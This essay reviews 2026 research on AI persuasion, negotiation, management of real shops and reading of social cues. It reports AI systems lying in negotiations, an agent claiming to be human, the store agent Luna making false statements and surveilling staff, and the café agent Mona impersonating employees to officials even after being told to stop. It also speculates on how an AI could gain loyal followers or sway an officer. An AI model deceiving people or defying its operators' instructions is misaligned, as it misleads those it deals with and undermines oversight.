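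A comparison of AI and human persuasion depends as much on which humans are chosen as on which AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. One question was whether illegal immigrants should get the lower tuition that American state colleges charge local residents. Talking to a chatbot raised support by 20.3 points, and watching the video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. That video estimate came from an earlier study, whose results Chen and colleagues adjusted to match their own participants.

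A video of this length can fit perhaps 150 spoken words and can't answer questions, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. The result is useful to campaigns because it shows that a conversation with an AI is more persuasive than an advertisement, but it doesn't show that the AI would be more persuasive than the advertisement's writer if both had the same amount of time.

The rise of 20.3 points also doesn't mean that these chatbots were more persuasive than those that beat the debaters. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported a policy, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged ratings from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 raises her own rating by only ten points, but she counts as a new supporter. If many people start near the middle, a small shift in the average rating can produce a large rise in the share of supporters.

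Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts and evidence as the *Science* study and found no overall benefit, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that volume explains everything. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a representative, were much more persuasive, but this could be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action to someone who has started to agree with it.

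The two teams measured information differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent named sources and numbers were, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted every checkable claim, with or without a source. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' second experiment also wrote about 11 times as much as the people they talked to, so their messages may have contained plenty of information under either instruction. Even so, the drop for GPT-5 is large. More facts evidently don't help every model, and how a model presents them probably matters too.

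### Training matters more than size

The *Science* study is also relevant to premise 2, because it tested whether more powerful models are automatically more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive on average. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and had different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were both probably much larger. General ability seems to bring some persuasive skill, but a model's size and exam results are poor guides to how persuasive it is.

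Optimizing specifically for persuasion helped more reliably. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

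This weakens the objection that AI can't learn to deal with people because hiring people for it to practise on would cost too much. A research team could afford enough practice to produce a measurable gain. But the gain was in short conversations about policy, where the results are known within minutes.

### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people in their four experiments. From the first three, 2,782 people rated the same stances again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

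In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, about a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months. The 2026 result is far larger than that, so most of the change seems to fade within weeks while a small part lasts. A shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election, though few people would call it control.

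A system that wanted steadier support would have to keep talking to people. Suppose someone has a conversation every month, each one adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the total survives until the next. The effect just after each conversation then approaches

$$\frac{12.9}{1 - 0.4} = 21.5$$

points. Under these assumptions the effect levels off after a few months. The sum also assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested over such a period. Claude's declining influence in the quiz is a reason to doubt it, at least for an AI that sometimes argues for things people know are false.

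### Getting people to listen

All these experiments paid their participants. Participants could usually leave after two exchanges, and most stayed much longer, but they had signed up for a study and set aside the time. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results haven't carried over to the real world because AIs "can't make you listen". Hackenburg and colleagues share some of this doubt, noting that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

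Low participation would limit what a campaign could gain from such conversations. If one voter in a hundred agreed to talk about politics for 15 minutes, a 13-point shift among those voters would move the average across all voters by only 0.13 points.

Getting people into a conversation is a much smaller problem for an AI they already consult for help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. People chose a promoted book 22.4% of the time when the search page listed those books near the top, and 61.2% of the time when the chatbot recommended them persuasively. Fewer than one in four people who used this chatbot noticed any steering. Labelling the books as sponsored, along with a warning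 beforehand, made no significant difference.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics. The companies that run the chatbots control access to this audience, and a new AI system acting on its own would have to build its own audience or take over someone else's. Access to an audience is therefore a form of granted power, much like the bank's billions in Hosu's example of the brilliant trader.

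Persuaders also do better when people know them. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they wrote to, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead may not hold against friends or doctors, whose messages can be unusually effective. A doctor who tells you to stop smoking needs fewer facts than the AI does, because you already trust her.

### From an opinion to an order

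Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments before recent elections in which about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that these were intentions and not votes. Voting differently takes slightly more effort than changing an opinion on a survey.

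Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points, while a mixture of tactics raised it by 23.7. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so this would help someone who leads a movement much more than someone who has to win over opponents.

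Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The quiz comes closest to testing this, because people lost money when they chose a wrong answer. Claude's misleading arguments cut their accuracy by 15.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the human persuaders' arguments. This is some evidence against the prediction, but the human persuaders were ordinary online workers offered a bonus, and the sums at stake were small. The donation experiment used professionals, but it tested whether people would give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity, which is hardly against their interests.

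Loyalty would mean that people kept supporting the AI after the conversation ended, even when this required sacrifice. The donation experiment tested whether support lasted by giving people another £1 about four and a half months later and again asking how much they would like to give. Neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect. On the scale from a poor salesman to total control over a listener, the AI in these experiments was about as persuasive as a very good salesman, and much less persuasive than a leader whose followers give up their jobs.

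Regular contact may produce a stronger attachment than one brilliant conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over several sessions with a chatbot, people came to feel closer to it, find it more useful, and tell it more about themselves. Feeling close to a chatbot doesn't mean that someone would make sacrifices for it. But together with the quiz result, this suggests that an AI system that wanted loyal followers would do better to give honest, helpful advice for years than to overwhelm people with facts of mixed quality. Such a system would also be much harder to recognise as a threat.

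Obedience depends less on persuasion, because a soldier can follow an order he thinks is stupid. He obeys because the officer outranks him, the army pays him, and he knows he would be punished if he refused. An AI system can't gain that kind of power over him by giving him facts for fifteen minutes. It would need another way, and the easiest might be to persuade the officer.

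## Whether AI can negotiate, manage people and keep relationships going

An officer who has already heard every argument might still change sides if someone offered him what he wanted. Such bargaining is probably a better test of social skill than a short chat about public policy, because a negotiator has to find out what the other person cares about and decide how much to ask for in return.

### Making the gain bigger and dividing it

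Suppose a clinic wants to hire a nurse. If she starts in September on a salary of $70,000, the clinic gains $4,000 compared with hiring its second choice, and she gains $4,000 compared with her best other job offer. If she starts in June instead, the clinic saves another $6,000 on temporary staff, and she loses $1,000 by cancelling a holiday. The earlier start raises their joint gain from $8,000 to $13,000, which negotiators call value creation.

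If the salary stayed the same, the clinic would get $10,000 of that gain and the nurse only $3,000, so she should ask for more money before she agrees to June. This is value claiming, since each extra dollar of salary moves a dollar of the gain from the clinic to her. If she gets another $3,500, each side gains $6,500.

In symbols, let u be what a deal is worth to one side and b what that side would get by walking away. The joint gain P and the first side's share of it are

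$$P = (u_1 - b_1) + (u_2 - b_2), \qquad p_1 = \frac{u_1 - b_1}{P}$$

Dividing P by the largest possible joint gain gives a score for value creation. If the June deal has the largest possible joint gain, the September deal scores 8,000/13,000, or about 0.62.

Real negotiators don't know each other's figures. If the clinic never mentions the temporary staff and the nurse never mentions the holiday, they may settle for September. But if she admits how little the holiday matters to her, the clinic may offer her only slightly more than $1,000 to start in June.

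In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on similar exercises, which they adapted from negotiation courses at an American business school. In a job-offer exercise with several terms to settle, 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the possible joint gain on average. GPT-5 paired with a copy of itself reached 96.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 paired with itself reached 80.0%. Both differences from the students' average were too large to put down to chance.

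Opus improved to 0.903 when the researchers added software that made it plan each round and track what the other side seemed to want. With this help, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 hardly changed, presumably because it had little room to improve.

Two copies of one model may cooperate unusually easily because they have the same habits, so sessions against humans are more informative. In 89 of these, a student sold a property to GPT-5, and they bargained only over the price, so whatever one gained the other lost. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of these sessions, chosen so that each side spoke first equally often. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain and the students took the rest. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may have been the easier role.

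In another 55 sessions, students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5 as a take-home assignment, just after a lesson on negotiations with several terms. The analysis covered 40 of these sessions, with half the students playing the recruiter and half the candidate. The students took 53.8% of the gain, but a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

So a model that is now more than a year old negotiated at least roughly as well as people who had just finished a negotiation course. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found students at this level do about as well as professionals. But the model's negotiations lasted at most six rounds of messages, and neither side had to deal with the other afterwards.

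Some models bargained in ways that might hurt them later. Zhu and colleagues had other AI models judge the transcripts for lies, and checked the judgements against human ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Grok 4 about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied about twice as often when price was the only issue, perhaps because the other side can't check a story about a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the gain, and models that made a better impression on the judges tended to get slightly less. A bad reputation does no harm in a single sale, but a diplomat who lied a third of the time would soon have trouble getting meetings.

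### Knowing what someone wants and using it

A good deal doesn't always show that the negotiator had a strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate understanding the other side from using that understanding. They had one AI agent sell a car to another, with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities.

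Each row of the table gives average results over 100 negotiations for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025. A score of 0 means the deal was no better than walking away, and 1 means it was ideal.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
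| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited. If the buyer badly wanted a luxury interior, these sellers tended to agree to it without charging extra, as a shrewd seller would have done. When a seller gave way on the model or the interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

The agents understood each other well enough. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and by halfway through a negotiation the informed buyers scored above 0.7 out of 1 for correctly naming the seller's main priorities. But they didn't use what they knew to make a plan that lasted several turns. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

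Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name, before every offer, something to give up and something to ask for. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The buyers did well mostly because their opponents were generous, which the contracts alone would not have shown. GPT-5's score of 0.960 with a copy of itself could have a similar explanation, since two accommodating agents will find many of the trades that help both. The property sales are harder to explain this way, because an accommodating buyer would have overpaid. Newer models may also be better at carrying out a plan than Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models Cosentino and colleagues tried.

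Evidence also suggests that more capable models bargain better, which is close to what premise 2 claims. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable almost never did. The most capable models also captured 98.9% of the possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the least capable.

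General ability predicted less well who got the larger share. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better. But Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. Of the variation in how the agents divided the gain that the experiment could explain, 90% came from how patient the researchers told them to be. An AI's owner can change its patience with a one-sentence instruction, while a human negotiator might need years to learn to sit calmly through a long silence.

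Liang and Xu contrast their results with Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees had Claude agents trade their belongings for them. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. All of them were versions of Claude, so this fits what Liang and Xu found within a single company's range of models. Intelligence seems to help an AI negotiator avoid bad deals and find good ones, but a clever model that tends to accommodate the other side can still give it most of the gain.

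### What tests of theory of mind miss

The car negotiations are also a warning about written tests of theory of mind. In the best-known kind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes research by Strachan and colleagues in which language models matched or beat humans on standard tests of this sort. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether the models understand beliefs or only recognise patterns from their training data.

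The informed car sellers had the buyer's preferences in front of them and would presumably have passed a written test on them, but they still gave away the luxury interior.

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should AI Read the Room?* that a system can do well on a benchmark without seeming socially intelligent to its users, and that users may credit a system with social skills even when it does badly on the tests. People confided in ELIZA, for example, although it would have failed any test of theory of mind.

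### Agents in charge of shops

A manager has to remember promises she made months earlier, whereas a negotiation can be over in minutes. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests whether AI can manage over that length of time by putting agents in charge of real businesses.

It started with Project Vend, a partnership with Anthropic in which an agent called Claudius ran a vending machine at Anthropic's headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius sold engraved tungsten cubes, lost money at first, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's employees talked it into steep discounts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent running another vending machine, which Andon Labs had helped to set up. They got it to give away its whole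 stock, and it went bankrupt.

AI agents have had some modest success at organising events and raising money. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models share a group chat and work towards a common goal, drew about two dozen people to a San Francisco park for an interactive story they had written. A human volunteer ran the event on the day because the agents couldn't be there in person. The same project had earlier raised around $2,000 for charity.

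In April 2026, Andon Labs began its most ambitious test of management by opening a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, the prices and the logo, and advertised for staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, for 5 to 15 minutes each. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant mentioned the camera, Luna explained that it was an AI and had no face.

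Luna, an AI agent running a boutique in San Francisco, hired two people without telling them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their boss. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it got one of them to come in at the last minute. Humans at Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name after 13 days, reports that the agent had built relationships with local artists, agreed to sell goods on their behalf, and started a book club. Local artists' work did appear on the shelves.

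The shop lost money. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), it had taken in roughly $20,000 after about five months and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. Rent, at $7,500 a month, would have come to nearly twice the shop's takings over that period. Luna also charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, which probably hurt sales.

### A boss who finds it hard to say no

Luna, an AI store manager, wrote friendly messages to its staff, granted time off generously, and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna did anything. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended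 dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

It might be more accurate to say that a human prompted an AI to agree to a dismissal. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna doesn't seem to have become stricter since. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded that there was no issue.

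Developers reward models for answers people like, which may explain some of this. A manager sometimes has to disappoint people, and an agent that avoids doing so will be pleasant to work for and easy to take advantage of. But Petersson also mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more money, so AI managers aren't necessarily soft. Even Luna didn't reliably follow employment law, and Andon Labs stepped in several times because of it. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists false statements and surveillance of the staff.

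An agent called Mona has run Andon Labs' café in Stockholm since April, with human baristas. In its first weeks, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

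Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported early sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on setting up. A newer model didn't solve the café's problems. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that in the summer Mona stopped ordering nearly all fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the takings.

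Plenty of new shops and cafés run by humans lose money too, and nobody ran an identical shop under a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs also says it wants to find out where agents fail, so it has little reason to hide their mistakes. Most of these mistakes happened because Luna and Mona forgot things, knew too little about kitchens, or pursued one aim, such as reducing waste, even when this hurt the business, rather than because they lacked charm. A human manager with these faults might go bankrupt despite being well liked.

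Luna's authority over its staff was granted power, since Andon Labs employed them and guaranteed their pay. Luna didn't need much social skill to get people to take its orders, because it had the company's backing, a job advertisement and a credit card.

### Dealing with a partner you know is an AI

Mona once wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did this again under a different colleague's name after its employers told it to stop. Mona may have been right about the officials, since experiments often find that people treat a partner worse if they think it is an AI.

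Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of the AI label by using only human players and labelling some of them as AI. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points in ten rounds with the same partners. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two players' labels but not their own.

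In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human. Others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap arose because they got less in the deals that included them. The difference started with the opening offers, where a player labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. The gap showed no clear sign of shrinking over the ten rounds.

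Whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a human made little difference. If this holds outside the laboratory, a person who uses an AI to bargain for her may bear some of the penalty. An AI system that works through a human ally would do better to let the ally negotiate.

Researchers call this the machine penalty, and it has turned up in many experiments. Hoshino and colleagues describe a study by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people played classic economic games and showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew the other player was a language model. But the results are mixed, according to the review of evidence in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played in groups and saw only the combined result, not what each member did. How the group behaved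 predicted how much people cooperated, but the AI label didn't.

Conversation may matter even more. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player got 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, steady cooperation would earn each player 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who betrayed in the first round, with both sides betraying from then on, would earn only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Cooperating is therefore the better choice for players who can trust their partner to cooperate too.

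Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. People who chatted before every round with another human cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty, meaning less cooperation with a machine than with a human, once the players could talk. They didn't test pairs of humans who couldn't talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty existed without conversation.

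People also played differently against the AI. The most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Nobody seemed to use it against the AI. About 40% of people cooperated unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% with a human. An AI could exploit people who never retaliate. But GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so we can't tell how many of these people would have kept cooperating if it had.

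These findings are fairly consistent. The bargaining players had only a label to judge by, and any points they gave away came out of their own total. Real AI systems can usually talk, and they can often offer something that benefits both sides. Even when the only issue is price, the penalty needn't be decisive. The business students presumably knew they were selling to an AI, and GPT-5 still got the better price.

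### Attachment that lasts

Comfort and friendship may depend more on who provides them. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which a response that made people feel heard lost some, but not all, of its effect when they learned that an AI had written it. A mourner who puts a condolence letter aside on learning that a program wrote it may still have taken some comfort from reading it.

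People also seem more willing to accept AI company for others than for themselves. Mathur and colleagues asked 200 American adults about socially intelligent AI in homes and hospitals, such as an agent that notices when someone is overwhelmed with work and suggests a break. They told participants to assume that the AI would be at least as good as an average human. Participants were still much more likely to be glad that such a service existed for others than to want it themselves, so their reluctance can't have been only about competence. Many worried about privacy and psychological harm.

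Surveys are a poor guide to how people will feel about a chatbot after a year of daily conversations. The best evidence of strong attachment is how users react when companies take a chatbot away. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users said their companion's personality had changed overnight, and some described their reaction as grief. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

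Something similar happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. The new model was better at most tasks, but many people complained that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old one back. Enough people cared about a particular model to make a large company reverse a decision, and as far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did nothing to organise them. However, some of them only missed a tool they were used to, and complaining online takes little effort.

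## How much voice, face and physical presence add

An employee who types "fine, I'll stay late" might be happy to help or about to resign. Her voice would give her manager a better idea of which, and her face might help too. Text also leaves out what people do together in person, such as shaking hands or sharing a meal. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used only text, so they can't show how much an AI system would gain from a voice or a body.

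Hearing and seeing people might help a system understand them, while having a voice, a face or a body might help it influence them.

### Reading voices and faces

Many tests of this ability rely on someone's opinion about what a person in a video was feeling. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people and AI models can tell if two people had met before, which has a definite answer. The test uses a 20-second clip from each of 96 conversations, half of them between strangers. Every pair discussed the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal whether they knew each other. People and AI models judged the clips from a transcript, the sound, or video with sound. Guessing would be right half the time.

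| What the judges had | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Neither people nor models did reliably better than guessing when they had only the transcripts. With sound or video, the best model was about as good as the majority vote of roughly 30 people, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Most models were much worse, and only three of the 26, all Google's, clearly beat guessing. Adding the picture to the sound helped people but did not change the models' best score.

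The best model on video leaned heavily towards answering "strangers". It was right about 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other. Psychologists use a quantity called d′ to separate a leaning like this from the ability to tell two cases apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of acquainted pairs that a judge calls acquainted, F is the share of strangers that the judge calls acquainted, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The model's d′ was 1.12 and the human majority's was 1.16. A judge who favors neither answer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. For a d′ of 1.12 this is about 71%, so the model could nearly match the majority's 72% just by answering "strangers" less often.

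Emotions are harder to score because trained observers often disagree about them. For *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) had at least three trained raters mark signals such as hesitation, stress and scepticism in recorded conversations. They scored models on how closely their answers matched the raters' combined judgement, with partial credit for near misses. The best general-purpose model scored 40.9 out of 100 on video. Five trained raters, each working alone and seeing the same kind of short clip as the models, averaged 38.9 on a sample of the clips. Ravi and colleagues, most of whom work for a company called Interhuman AI, do not rank people against models. Neither a model nor one person with a short clip could be expected to match the combined judgement fully, because it came from several raters who had also seen the surrounding conversation.

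Training on roughly 20 hours of labelled conversation raised a small open model's score from about 20 to 44. A developer who wanted a model to read faces and voices better probably wouldn't need much data to make progress.

Sound can partly make up for a face that is hard to see. In *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 49.8 out of 100 at recognising emotions in videos with poor facial detail, and 37.3 without sound. None of the seven models reached 50.

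People have a clearer lead at following a social story. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose plot branches according to the player's choices, so it shows what would have happened if a character had acted differently. On questions about a character's intentions, people were right 93% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. On questions about the alternative outcomes, people scored 88% and the model 62%. This second ability matters a lot for influence, since anyone choosing between two ways of breaking bad news has to predict how each would go. But Gemini 3 Pro is now about a year old, and one game may be a poor guide to real life.

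*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on videos of real social situations and scored their reasons as well as their answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 92 out of 100 for noticing who had said and done what, but 48 for judging whether and when to respond, the best timing score among 17 models. Even when models picked the right moment, the video contradicted or only weakly supported their reasons in almost half of the answers. There was no human score for comparison, so people might also find these questions hard.

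Some mechanical problems with timing are getting easier to solve. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, describe GPT-Live, a voice system OpenAI released in July 2026 that can listen while it speaks and cope with interruptions. It is harder for an AI to tell when someone who has just lost a parent would rather sit in silence for a minute.

High scores on such tests can also be misleading. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that language models could answer about 23% of the questions in one well-known benchmark without video or sound. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, one small model got 64% of the answers right from the questions alone and 77% when given all the material. A model can also match a human score without working the way people do. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) gave an older model the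 eyes test with the photographs upside down. The model made different kinds of mistakes than it did with upright photographs, whereas people's mistakes changed only in degree.

The best models therefore seem to read strangers in short clips about as well as an ordinary person does, which is not very well. A person who has known someone for years has much more information to use.

### Giving a chatbot a voice and a face

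Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested whether a voice and a face make a chatbot more persuasive. Of the 576 Americans who took part, 481 discussed sustainable shopping for at least five minutes with a text chatbot or one of four talking avatars: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. The other 95 had no conversation. Before and afterwards, participants chose between a version with more packaging and one with less for each of four products.

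All four avatars led people to make more low-packaging choices than the text chatbot did, by an average of 0.40 to 0.60 out of four choices, or 10 to 15 percentage points. The chatbot did no better than no conversation. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman avatar, which had the same facts and similar instructions. That avatar still led to 0.40 more low-packaging choices than the chatbot.

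Nobody bought anything, though, and none of the conversations made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information. Half the participants came back about two months later. Only those who had talked to the whale still made significantly more low-packaging choices (0.66 more) than the people who had talked to nobody. The whale was not clearly more effective than the other avatars. Some people had also talked to their avatar again in the meantime, so the first conversation may not explain the whole effect.

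Other experiments have found less. Both researchers had also worked on an earlier study, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, in which 69 people talked to an AI version of themselves 30 years older and another 23 talked to a neutral chatbot. The older self appeared as text, as a voice or as an animated face. All three made people feel more connected to their future selves than the neutral chatbot did, and the differences between them were not significant. But each group had only 23 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of this size at the usual 5% level, the difference would have to be about

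$$d \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{23}} \approx 0.83$$

standard deviations, which is large. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the face. The format did affect what people talked about. Text conversations were mostly about careers, while people who spoke aloud were more likely to talk about the meaning of their lives.

Research on political messages suggests that a video adds fairly little to the words in it. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments using 72 clips, in which 7,609 Americans saw a clip, read a detailed transcript of it, or saw neither. Compared with the transcript, video made people more likely to believe that the events shown had really happened, but it had a much smaller effect on their opinions. The transcript alone changed opinions at least about half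 as much as the video did. This pattern was stable across messages and types of people, so it is more reliable than the avatar result, which comes from a single experiment.

A voice doesn't seem to make much difference to loneliness either. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. According to Hamada and Gu, the format had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised with others. Albrecht and colleagues add that the voices had some benefits over text at first, but that these faded with longer use.

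This trial doesn't contradict the avatar experiment, because it measured people's wellbeing over a month rather than their choices just after a conversation, and its voices had no faces. Every avatar in the earlier experiment had both a voice and a face, so it's unclear which one mattered. Hamada and Gu have built software that adds an animated character to an ordinary voice chatbot. Researchers could use it to test the effect of the face separately, but Hamada and Gu haven't yet done so.

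### AI interviewers

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that let AI voice agents interview job applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the experiment randomly assigned 67,056 people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 who were not offered the choice. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interviews and a standardised test.

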